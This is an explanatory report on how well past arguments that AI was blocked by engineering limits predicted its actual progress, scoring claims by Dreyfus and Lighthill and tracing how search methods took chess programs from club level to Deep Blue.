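# How well past arguments from present engineering limits have predicted AI capability

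## What is an argument from present engineering limits?

An argument from present engineering limits (for short, an argument from limits) is an argument that artificial intelligence will not gain some capability, or will not gain it by some date, because a necessary resource or method is currently missing. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at the board game Go. Google's program AlphaGo defeated the Go master Lee Se-dol in 2016, less than nineteen years later, and Hut admitted he had been "way off" in a follow-up article that the Deccan Herald reprinted.

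Many assurances about AI safety rest on claims about what AI cannot do, or cannot do yet. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) surveys the usual ones: dangerous systems are centuries away, no clear path leads to them from current methods, or they are impossible. Developers sometimes offer a narrower assurance, the inability argument, that a model is acceptable because it cannot do the harmful thing, no matter what anyone wants. How much these assurances are worth depends partly on how often earlier arguments from limits were correct.

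### Three premises

Spelled out in full, an argument from limits has three premises:

1. The task needs a certain amount of some resource. This is the requirement estimate, and it always assumes some method of doing the task.
2. That amount will not be available by the date in question.
3. No other method will do the task with what is available. Such a method, if someone found it, would be a workaround.

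The case of Go shows all three. The New York Times estimated that a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had just beaten the world chess champion, would need a year and a half to choose one move by searching ahead. Nobody expected hardware to close a gap of that size soon. The alternative was to give the program a human player's feel for patterns, which programmers who had tried it found extremely difficult. Nobody ever refuted the estimate, but AlphaGo never had to search on that scale because it learned the patterns from recorded games and from play against itself.

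An invented example shows how each premise can fail separately. Suppose a delivery depot wants a computer to find the shortest route each night for a van with fifteen parcels. The depot's engineer argues that this will remain impossible for five years. Fifteen stops have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, and the depot's machine checks a million orders a second, so the job would take fifteen days when only eight hours are available each night.

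The engineer may have overestimated how much computation the task requires. If several parcels go to the same address and the van makes only twelve stops, there are 479 million possible orders, and the old machine can check them all in eight minutes. The engineer may also have underestimated the computing speed available to the depot. If the depot buys or rents a machine fifty times as fast, it can check all 1.3 trillion orders in a little over seven hours.

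The remaining possibility is a workaround that avoids listing whole rounds. For each set of stops, and each possible last stop in that set, the new program keeps only the shortest route that visits the whole set and ends there. It builds the routes for larger sets from those for smaller ones. For fifteen stops this takes fewer than two million comparisons, or about two seconds at the old machine's pace, and it finds the same shortest round. It needs memory for roughly a quarter of a million entries, which the depot has. The engineer's arithmetic was correct for listing every round, but nobody had to use that method.

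If a premise fails, the conclusion loses its support but may still be true. The depot may still never buy the software, for example. Because the argument needs all three premises, it is weaker than it seems. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument only about a 50% chance of holding. An argument with no date is weaker still, because "never" requires the shortage to last forever and no workaround ever to be found.

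People who argue from present engineering limits seldom state their premises. Turing (1950) discussed a family of objections of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X might be learning from experience or doing something really new, and noted that their proponents usually gave no support for them. Turing thought they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, all of them clumsy and built for one narrow purpose. Many of those machines' shortcomings came from tiny storage. Until shortly before Turing wrote, machines that could hold even a thousand digits were very rare, and Turing thought the complaint that machines lacked variety was really a complaint about their memory.

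### Compute, training, inference and parameters

Most arguments from limits about today's AI concern neural networks, and four terms recur in them. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. Its *parameters* are the numbers, mainly the strengths of the connections, that determine its output for a given input. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes them as learned values because no programmer chooses them. During *training*, developers run enormous numbers of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. *Inference* is the use of the trained model, for instance when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip.

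*Compute* is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes, though the word can also mean the chips that do the calculating. Researchers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the computing alone costs around $500 million.

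A shortage that limits training may not limit use, or the reverse. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, so a model that only a handful of companies can afford to train may still be cheap for everyone else to use. Memory matters most directly when a model is run, because the machine has to hold the parameters or fetch them quickly. The balance between training and use also changes. Recent "reasoning" models work through a problem in many written steps before answering, which improves the answers but makes each one more expensive.

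### Four kinds of limit

A physical limit is a bound set by the laws of nature, which no engineering can remove. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd derived bounds on the speed and memory of any possible computer from the speed of light, the quantum scale and the gravitational constant. These bounds are very loose. Markov (2014) notes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that Lloyd's analysis would allow Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue for 150 years, while the chip industry's consensus was ten to twenty. Chips also use far more energy than the physical minimum. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a 100-watt chip that switches a billion gates three billion times a second uses over ten thousand times that on every switch.

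A few physical limits do constrain chip design. Light travels about six centimetres in one cycle of a chip running at five billion cycles a second. That is not far from the size of the chip, and signals in real wires are slower, so designers keep communication on the chip local where they can.

Mathematical theorems belong with the laws of physics because engineering can't remove them either, but they often rule out less than people suppose. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever halt. Programmers still settle the question for particular programs when they review each other's code, as Markov points out. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) makes a similar point about the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which imply that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance.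 These theorems still allow for a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever encounter.

An engineering limit, by contrast, comes from present machines, data, money or methods, and later work may move it. It is easy to mistake for a physical limit. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and diffraction restricts how small a spot light can make. For the 193-nanometre lasers and lenses in use, the standard formula gives a minimum of about 69 nanometres, which would rule out transistors with 65-nanometre features. Yet manufacturers kept the lasers and went on to the 45-, 22- and 14-nanometre generations. They changed the illumination and used software to shift the edges of the pattern on the mask until the blurred image came out right. Diffraction still applied, but the mask no longer had to resemble the circuit, as had been assumed. Markov generalises that when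 a limit obstructs progress, "understanding its assumptions is a key to circumventing it".

Engineering limits come in three kinds. The most familiar is a shortage of compute, memory, data, energy or money. Estimates of these shortages become outdated as supply grows and as better methods reduce the need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, and cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. If both rates held, a training job that needs a thousand times the compute of this year's largest run would become feasible in two to three years.

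Growth can also stop. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it used so much power in so small a space that it needed awkward cooling. Forecasters had expected 10 gigahertz from a chip generation that ran at three to four. The limit on clock speed held, and manufacturers responded by putting several processors on one chip. Money is perhaps the least predictable of the quantities, since investors who see no revenue may stop paying for larger runs. Electricity supply is slow to expand because power plants take years to build, whereas a better algorithm is only software.

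It is harder to predict when a missing method will be found. In their 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons, a rudimentary early neural network, could solve only very limited kinds of problem. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) places the book at the start of the first "AI winter", a period of lost confidence and reduced funding. The proof was sound, but it applied only to perceptrons. Networks with many layers had existed since the 1970s, but they became widely successful only around 2010, with huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. So part of what had looked like a missing method was a lack of data and computing power. Discovery can also take longer than predicted. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, declared that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

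The machine may also lack knowledge. In the 1980s companies built expert systems, programs that follow rules supplied by human specialists. These failed in situations the rules did not cover, because the specialists relied on common sense without noticing and so never wrote it into the rules. People can fill such a gap slowly by hand, one fact at a time, or have a program extract the knowledge from examples. The second approach turns a shortage of knowledge into a shortage of data and compute, both of which grow over time. This is one reason to ask exactly what a critic thought was missing. "The machine does not know enough about the world" and "nobody has enough text and chips to teach it" can describe the same failure, but they suggest very different dates for when machines will overcome it.

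### Arguments that put no bound on performance

Some of the best-known arguments against AI do not depend on engineering limits. In the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions for manipulating the symbols. The answers are correct, and the people outside believe they are dealing with a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, that a program can make a computer appear to understand language but cannot produce real understanding. Because the argument grants that the program performs perfectly, nothing a computer does could count against it, and it cannot be scored as a prediction of capability.

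In 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied by imagining a machine that could defend its choice of words under questioning, and doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss it. Their dispute is about what good performance would prove, and both sides can expect the same performance from machines.

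The intuitions behind such arguments sometimes lead to predictions. Armstrong and colleagues derive one from the intuitions behind the Chinese Room. If only brain-like things understand, a team that builds with brain-like components should, other things being equal, have a better chance of matching human conversation than a team that writes ordinary programs. This prediction can be tested, though Searle's argument does not commit him to it.

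Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the AI research of the 1960s, is hard to classify because his reasons were largely philosophical, about the role of context and unconscious processes in human thought, while his conclusions were about performance. He argued that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of human language and that the boundary of what they could do might be near. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with seeing, in 1965, both that the optimism of the day would fade and why. They also note that digital computers later beat everyone at chess and produced understandable translations of most passages. Since Dreyfus's claims can be checked against what happened, they can go into the record alongside the engineers' claims.

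## Can old claims about limits be scored fairly?

Most old claims about what machines would never do survive as quotations, and people usually repeat a quotation because it turned out to be absurd. Armstrong and colleagues open their discussion of forecasting with one: "There will never be a bigger plane built." They attribute it to a Boeing engineer talking about an airliner that held ten people, but give no name, date or source. If another engineer said in 1933 that no airliner would carry five hundred passengers within thirty years, that engineer was right, and nobody quotes the remark. A record of famous quotations will therefore make arguments from limits look worse than they were.

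Collections of forecasts have a similar weakness. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. About 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

### Misquotation

Some famous quotations are also unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years", and writers on AI hype still cite the remark. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust it. Minsky denied the statement when it appeared and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. According to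 Raphael, the article described the Stanford robot Shakey hurrying from office to office, although nobody had demonstrated the robot to the reporter. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled thinking at the time that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky using that range dates from 1981, so the recollection doesn't prove what he believed in 1970.

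Herbert Simon did forecast in 1960 that machines would be able to do all human work within twenty years. In the same passage, though, he expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so it is less clear that he was forecasting a machine equal to a person.

Readers also distort the sceptics' claims by turning "not now" into "never". Dreyfus (1965) wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess." Minsky's collaborator Seymour Papert (1968) discussed this point in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* under the heading "Computers Can't Play Chess". Dreyfus had partly invited the misreading by writing that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not, though he then conceded that for chess this was "only a practical objection".

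The applied mathematician James Lighthill was more careful. In his survey of AI, printed with replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he declined to speculate beyond the year 2000. His conclusion about programs that would compose their own lessons for pupils was only that the 1970s were the wrong decade to begin work on them.

### Forecasters as their own judges

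Forecasters who score themselves tend to be generous. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made detailed predictions about the world in 2009. Reviews he commissioned rated 102 of 108 predictions correct in one count and 127 of 147 in another. The second count is the source of a widely repeated figure of 86%. Its 127 include twelve that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two.

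Outsiders scored the forecasts much lower. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade as many as they could in a random order. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 grades, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. In a second group, which worked under looser conditions, the shares were 30% and 57%. The programmer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list behind the 86% figure and found 7% of it accurate.

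Honest scorers can produce a range from 7% to 94%, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which is one success out of two, but the statement would be a failure if graded as a single prediction. Predictions also overlap, so one idea can be counted twice. A forecaster who expects chips to keep improving can say so once, or say it separately about laptops and supercomputers and get two successes or two failures.

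Even a fixed set of grades can support different verdicts. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy rated Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", relying on the 2013 grading and a later one of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019. Luu objected that Karnofsky had counted "weakly true" as true, although a prediction that is only weakly true is false as written. Luu also objected to pooling all the grades. About 12% of the volunteers' grades for the 2019 forecasts were "true", but that doesn't mean 12% of the forecasts were true. Luu looked instead at the average grade for each of the 105 forecasts. Only three were closer to "true" than to "weakly true", and 32 came out as "false".

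One or two graders who read a forecast differently can pull down its average, though. Fourteen of the same forecasts had "true" as their most common grade. A scorer can avoid some of these disputes by defining success beforehand and grading each question separately.

### From an argument to a claim that can fail

Scoring an argument requires first working out what it rules out. Armstrong and colleagues treat any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and they describe how to extract one from an argument that doesn't contain one explicitly. The scorer looks for the most reasonable version of the argument that events could contradict. Scorers may be tempted to stretch an opponent's claim or narrow their own, as Schopenhauer advises in his manual on always being right. The extracted prediction is usually weaker than the argument first seemed, and the person who made the argument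 may disown it.

The scorer then identifies the argument's assumptions, including any its author never considered. In 1961, for example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that machines could not match the human mind. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a Gödel sentence, a formula that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of it. The system cannot prove that sentence, but a person outside the system can supposedly see that it is true. Lucas concluded that people can do something no machine can.

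Armstrong and colleagues point out that the argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not limit what a machine can achieve in practice. The nearest testable claim is that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. The hidden assumption is that a program on a real computer behaves like a perfect logician who instantly knows every consequence of the axioms. If real programs are as inconsistent and limited as people are, the theorem does not establish a difference between them.

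Some forecasts just extend a trend, so they have few premises to inspect. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing these by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law does fairly well on this test, as they could think of few ways to break it in a lasting technological civilisation. It may have needed free markets, though, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

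Scorers also have to guard against hindsight. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was bound to happen and to misremember their own forecasts as correct. Armstrong and colleagues therefore go by what an author wrote at the time and ignore later explanations. Dreyfus, for example, later said that he had never called AI's achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues reply that his 1965 paper strongly suggests a bound on progress.

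### The four marks

Each old claim in this report gets four marks, in answer to four questions:

1. Was the limit real? The answer is yes if the resource or method really was missing when the author wrote, at least for the approach the author had in mind.
2. Did it block the capability? The answer is yes if the shortage held people up for a substantial time, or still does. It is no if they could reach the capability without waiting for the missing thing.
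3. Was the timing right? This compares the author's date with what happened. "Never" counts as a date, and it fails on the day the capability arrives.
4. Was the reason right? The answer is yes if the capability came when somebody supplied the missing thing, or if it is still waiting for that. It is no if a workaround made the missing thing unnecessary.

A capability counts as having arrived when a system first does the task at about the level the author discussed. Many capabilities developed gradually, so some dates are approximate, and "partly" is sometimes the fairest score.

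The engineer at the delivery depot thought that planning the best route would stay impossible for five years because the computer could not list every round in one night. Suppose a better program solved the problem after three years without listing every round. The limit was real and did hold the depot up, but the engineer was wrong about both the date and the reason.

Choosing examples because they are interesting would reintroduce selection bias, so the scores below cover every limit on AI performance that Dreyfus and Lighthill claimed in two complete documents.

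### Dreyfus in 1965

In his paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, Dreyfus found the same sequence in game playing, problem solving and translation: early success on easy cases, then large promises, then stagnation. Work on pattern recognition had started late and stalled early, without easy early successes. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years. The best-known chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960.

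His explanation was that people have three abilities that programs lacked. They take account of things at the edge of their attention, as when a chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece. They can tell which features of a problem are essential. And they tolerate ambiguity, settling the meaning of a word only as far as the occasion requires. Dreyfus argued that a digital computer can use only facts that somebody has made explicit. In ordinary life the list of possibly relevant facts is endless, so a program can never finish examining them all, and if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss the one that matters.

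Dreyfus used this argument to sort intelligent activity into four areas. He thought computers could handle simple association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and simple formal tasks, such as noughts and crosses. They could make only slight progress on complex formal tasks, such as chess and difficult proofs, and everyday activities, such as using language and recognising faces, were "totally intractable". Significant progress in the last two areas would require an entirely different sort of computer, whose only known prototype was the human brain.

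The large language models in the table are neural networks that developers train to predict text.

| Claim | When and how the capability came | Limit real? | Blocked? | Timing right? | Reason right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs cannot single out the promising moves | Master strength in 1983, world champion's in 1997; faster search | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Go needs a feel for the whole board | 2016; neural networks guiding a search | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
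| Open-ended problems need a sense of what is essential | Early 2020s; large language models | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Difficult proofs need intuition | An open problem in 1996, by search; many more in the 2020s, with language models | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Good translation needs context and knowledge of the world | Readable in the 2000s, good from about 2016; learning from translated text | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
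| A machine cannot learn a language without the human abilities | About 2020; large language models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No versatile print reader is in sight | 1976; features that many typefaces share | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Faces and distorted patterns have no usable list of traits | 2010s; neural networks learning from photographs | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| A program betting on horses cannot list all the relevant facts | By about 1990; statistics combined with the public odds | Yes | No | No | No |
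| Simulating the brain from its physics takes too long | Not yet for a human brain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two of the four areas need a new kind of computer | 2010s and 2020s, on digital computers | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

Dreyfus also discussed optical illusions, but mainly as evidence about how people perceive, so they have no row.

The programs of 1965 lacked the abilities Dreyfus said they lacked, and these gaps usually held researchers up for decades. Simon, by contrast, had promised a computer chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus also made a good practical suggestion, that a chess player with a machine to work out the variations would be a formidable opponent, and such partnerships later played at a very high level. Most of his timing was wrong because he expected that digital computers would never gain the missing abilities.

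Whether Dreyfus's reasons were right depends on the case. He grouped chess and Go as games that require intuition about the whole board as well as detailed calculation. Chess programs reached the top mainly by calculation, while the program that won at Go combined calculation with a learned ability to judge whole positions, much as his scheme required. He also gave a quarrel between jockey and owner as an example of a fact that no horse-racing program could be sure to include. Gamblers who hear about such a quarrel change their bets, so a program that uses the public odds gets some benefit from the fact even if nobody entered it.

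Dreyfus came closest to the truth about rules. He held that people learn everyday skills from good examples, and that no list of traits would be enough to recognise a face. The neural networks that eventually recognised faces and translated text learned from examples rather than from rules that people wrote out. Dreyfus also quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who hoped for a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities".

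He wrongly thought that this called for a different kind of machine. He agreed that a digital computer could in principle imitate a brain-like device, but he dismissed the idea in practice because nobody knew the brain's equations, and solving them would take far too long. This requirement estimate assumed an exact physical simulation. Networks of simple numerical units, far cruder than a brain, turned out to be enough, and they run on digital chips.

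By 1968, Papert had identified the general weakness when he complained that Dreyfus took the failure of one procedure as a sign that no procedure would work. Dreyfus assumed, for example, that a program must search a long list item by item, though programmers knew faster ways. He also ignored the size of computers. Papert asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where existing ones had failed, and joked that Dreyfus's theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Computers have since improved by much more than a factor of a million.

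Papert was less convincing when he denied that AI had stagnated. He noted that Dreyfus relied on early papers, and that a chess program had since beaten Dreyfus. But chess was one of AI's stronger areas, and good translation and reliable face recognition were still more than forty years away.

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues judged that Dreyfus was often "right for the right reasons", particularly about ambiguity in language. They thought he went wrong by pushing his predictions to extremes and by failing to foresee that researchers would develop new methods for the problems he described. Language models now resolve most everyday ambiguities from context, so this verdict needs narrowing. Dreyfus had the right reasons for expecting hand-written rules to fail, but those reasons did not extend to everything a digital computer can run.

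### Lighthill in 1973

Britain's Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's survey because it was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. Lighthill worked on fluid dynamics and had no background in AI. He spent two months reading and asking questions. His report caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the multiplication of possibilities with each added step or fact. If a theorem-proving program can continue in twenty ways at every step, there are about ten trillion possible ten-step sequences, and a computer twenty times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. Lighthill therefore thought more computing power would not overcome this problem. The successful programs depended on detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject. DENDRAL,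 for example, did well at inferring the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements because its designers had studied that one problem carefully.

Since Lighthill would not look past 2000, the table reads his undated claims as applying up to that year.

| Claim | When and how the capability came | Limit real? | Blocked? | Timing right? | Reason right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting is "completely out of reach" | 1990s; neural networks learning from samples | Yes | Yes | No | None given |
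| Machines can learn to recognise only a tiny spoken vocabulary | General dictation in the 1990s, conversation in the 2010s; learning from recordings | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Versatile, commercially valuable translation is unlikely | Rough systems before 2000, broadly useful ones after; learning from translated text | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| The combinatorial explosion defeats theorem proving by pure logic | An open problem in 1996; many more in the 2020s, with language models | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
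| Telling everyday objects apart takes too much computer time | 2012; neural networks on fast parallel chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Hand-eye coordination has little hope of nearing human levels | Only in part; warehouse robots from the 2010s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess programs are at club level, and masters beat them easily | Master strength in 1983, world champion's in 1997; faster search | Yes | Yes | No | No |
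| Conversation cannot extend far beyond a toy world | Early 2020s; large language models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| The 1970s are too early for programs that compose their own lessons | Early 2020s; large language models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No general learning system with a large store of knowledge in the 20th century | About 2020; large language models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Lighthill also thought that clever software "may" be unable to reproduce the way the human nervous system organises itself, but this claim is too hedged to score.

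Lighthill's timing was far better than Dreyfus's. Five of his ten claims were right on timing, and only two were plainly wrong. Part of the reason is that "not before 2000" is a much safer forecast than "never on a digital computer". But he was also right to doubt the respected scientists who wrote to him in 1972 that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

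Lighthill's explanation holds up less well. The combinatorial explosion still makes it impractical for a program to try every combination. But he also applied the argument to learning, claiming that a speech recogniser could adapt to new speakers only if its vocabulary was about as small as the ten digits. The dictation programs of the 1990s learned from recordings and handled many thousands of words. They discarded all but the most promising partial interpretations as they went, much as the depot's better program kept only the shortest partial routes.

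The 21 rows in the two tables are not independent tests. Handwriting, speech, translation, faces and conversation all became possible through programs that learn from large numbers of examples, so a sceptic who failed to foresee that one development would be at least partly wrong on all of them. The choice of documents may also favour the sceptics, since both are famous partly because hard times for AI followed them. Every limit was real at the time of writing, which is unsurprising because the documents mostly reported failures that researchers had already admitted.

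In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy defended the field he had helped to found against Lighthill's criticism. He objected that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. This is a fair correction to Lighthill's history, but it doesn't show that researchers had overcome the problem. McCarthy himself admitted that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics.

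McCarthy had a better answer to Lighthill's comparison with conventional engineering. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system that outperformed human pilots without any AI. McCarthy pointed out that the system had radio signals giving the aircraft's position and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. He argued that landing on an unprepared dirt strip, which might have potholes or cows on it, would require AI. Lighthill's example was weaker evidence than it seemed, because conventional engineering had succeeded at an easier version of the task.

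McCarthy also conceded that AI research had been "only moderately successful" so far. He said too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked. He also acknowledged that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with specific dates, which failed because the schemes were not as general as the inventors believed.

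On chess, the critic and the defender made a similar mistake. McCarthy had bet £250 that programs would play much better by 1978, and lost. He thought master-level play would take more than better search, because a program would have to recognise patterns of position and probably divide a problem into parts. A machine reached master strength five years after the bet expired, mainly by searching faster.

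## Did the number of possible moves keep computers from mastering chess and Go?

Lighthill was right that a much faster computer sees only slightly further ahead in chess, and this stayed true during the decades in which chess programs rose from beginner to world champion. His reasoning implied that faster search would therefore help little, but seeing slightly further made programs play much better. In Go, the number of moves was a smaller obstacle than it seemed, and the main problem was that programmers lacked a way to judge a position.

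### The game tree

A chess program represents the game as a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each possible reply is a branch from there. Because a "move" in chess often means a turn by each side, programmers call one player's turn a half-move.

In 1950, Claude Shannon estimated the number of possible chess games. A player has about thirty legal moves at each turn, so there are roughly a thousand ways to play a move and its reply. A typical game lasts about forty such pairs, which gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible games. A computer that examined them all would play perfectly, but even the fastest one-kilogram computer that Lloyd's physical bounds allow, at about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, would need more than 10⁶¹ years to list them.

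A program can play well without searching to the end of the game, though. Shannon proposed that it look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula called an *evaluation function*. The simplest formulas add up the pieces, with a pawn worth one, a knight three and a queen nine. The program assumes that it will choose the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the lowest, and it works back from these scores to the best first move.

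Shannon thought even a search three moves ahead for both sides would be too slow. It meant examining about a billion positions, which would take sixteen minutes at a million positions a second, a speed he considered very optimistic. He favoured programs that would consider only the promising moves. Programmers spent most of the next two decades trying to write them, but the programs often discarded the best move. The strongest of them, MIT's Mac Hack, played about as well as an average tournament player.

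### Alpha-beta pruning

A different method discards moves without that risk. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, gives the example of a program that has found a safe move and is now considering one that leaves its queen undefended. Once the program finds that the opponent can take the queen for nothing, it can drop the move without examining the opponent's other replies. Programmers call this *alpha-beta pruning*, after the two bounds the program keeps on the score each side can already secure. The program still finds a move as good as a full search to the same depth would.

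Chess positions have about 35 legal moves on average, according to Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*. Eight half-moves therefore give 35⁸, or about 2.25 trillion, lines of play. Suppose the correct score is one pawn in White's favour. To prove that White can get at least a pawn, the program needs one good move at each of White's four turns, but it must check all 35 replies at each of Black's. That makes 35⁴ lines, or about 1.5 million. To prove that Black can hold White to a pawn takes another 35⁴ lines, with the roles reversed. The two proofs share only the line in which both sides play their best, so the total is

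2 × 35⁴ − 1 = 3,001,249.

This is 750,000 times fewer lines than a full search. A program saves this much only if it always tries the best move first, and saves nothing if it always tries the worst move first. It cannot know in advance which move is best, but rough rules such as "try captures first" get fairly close to the ideal. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that in practice each extra half-move multiplied the work by about six, compared with 38 without pruning.

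Pruning therefore made the number of positions to search grow more slowly with depth, but the growth was still exponential. A computer twenty times as fast could look 1.7 half-moves further ahead with pruning, and about 0.8 without it.

Programmers also found other ways to make search more efficient. They stored positions in memory so that a program would not analyse the same position again when it arose from a different order of moves. They also made programs search beyond the usual depth when captures were still possible, because a count of the pieces halfway through an exchange is misleading. Hsu cites a measurement in which this extra search was as useful as searching four half-moves deeper. It multiplied the work by two to four, whereas searching four half-moves deeper can multiply it by a thousand.

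In 1974 a team at Northwestern University stopped having its chess program pick out promising moves, because the program could search all the moves in less time than it needed to choose among them. Later versions passed expert level in 1979. Belle, a special-purpose machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, reached master level in 1983.

### What an extra half-move was worth

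Thompson measured the value of deeper search by making Belle play against a copy of itself that was identical except that it looked a half-move further. Heinz (2000) summarises the results in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*. In the first experiment, with depths from three to eight half-moves, each extra half-move added an average of 246 rating points. On the chess rating scale, an average tournament player has about 1500 points and a master 2200, and a player with a 200-point advantage should score about 76%. In the second experiment, with depths from four to nine, the average gain was 217 points, with ratings rising slightly less steeply from a depth of six.

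Each match lasted only twenty games, which is too few to show whether the gains were shrinking. In one match the deeper copy won 16–4. By Heinz's method, that score is compatible with a true advantage of about 90 to more than 600 rating points. He estimated that a reliable answer would take at least a thousand games per match, and played 17,150 games between copies of the commercial program Fritz 6, at depths from five to twelve. The gains did shrink at greater depths, where the copy that looked further ahead won less often and drew more often, though it didn't lose more often.

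In 1990, Hans Berliner, Gordon Goetsch, Murray Campbell and Carl Ebeling used the same kind of experiment to argue for a limit, in *Measuring the Performance Potential of Chess Programs*. They compared their machine Hitech with Lotech, a version with much of the chess knowledge removed. Searching an extra half-move deep raised Hitech's rating by 195 points and Lotech's by 232, and the gains seemed to flatten from a depth of six. They concluded that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce championship chess in the foreseeable future.

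Their data supported this only weakly. Each match had sixteen games, so the flattening could have been due to chance. If Lotech's larger gain was real, it would suggest that search can partly make up for missing knowledge.

### Deep Blue

Campbell co-wrote a much more optimistic forecast the same year. He, Hsu and colleagues had built Deep Thought, the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. It examined 750,000 positions a second, and they expected its successor to examine a billion. Assuming that strength would keep rising with speed as it had before, they calculated that the successor would have a rating of 3400, about 500 points above world champion Garry Kasparov's record rating. They thought speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger to Kasparov, and that with other improvements it might beat him as soon as 1992.

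Kasparov replied that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!" He thought the best players could prepare for a machine's weaknesses.

He was right at first. The 1996 version of Deep Blue had 216 chess chips and examined 50 to 100 million positions a second. It was level with Kasparov after four games, but by then he had found its weaknesses, and he won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone was apparently not enough.

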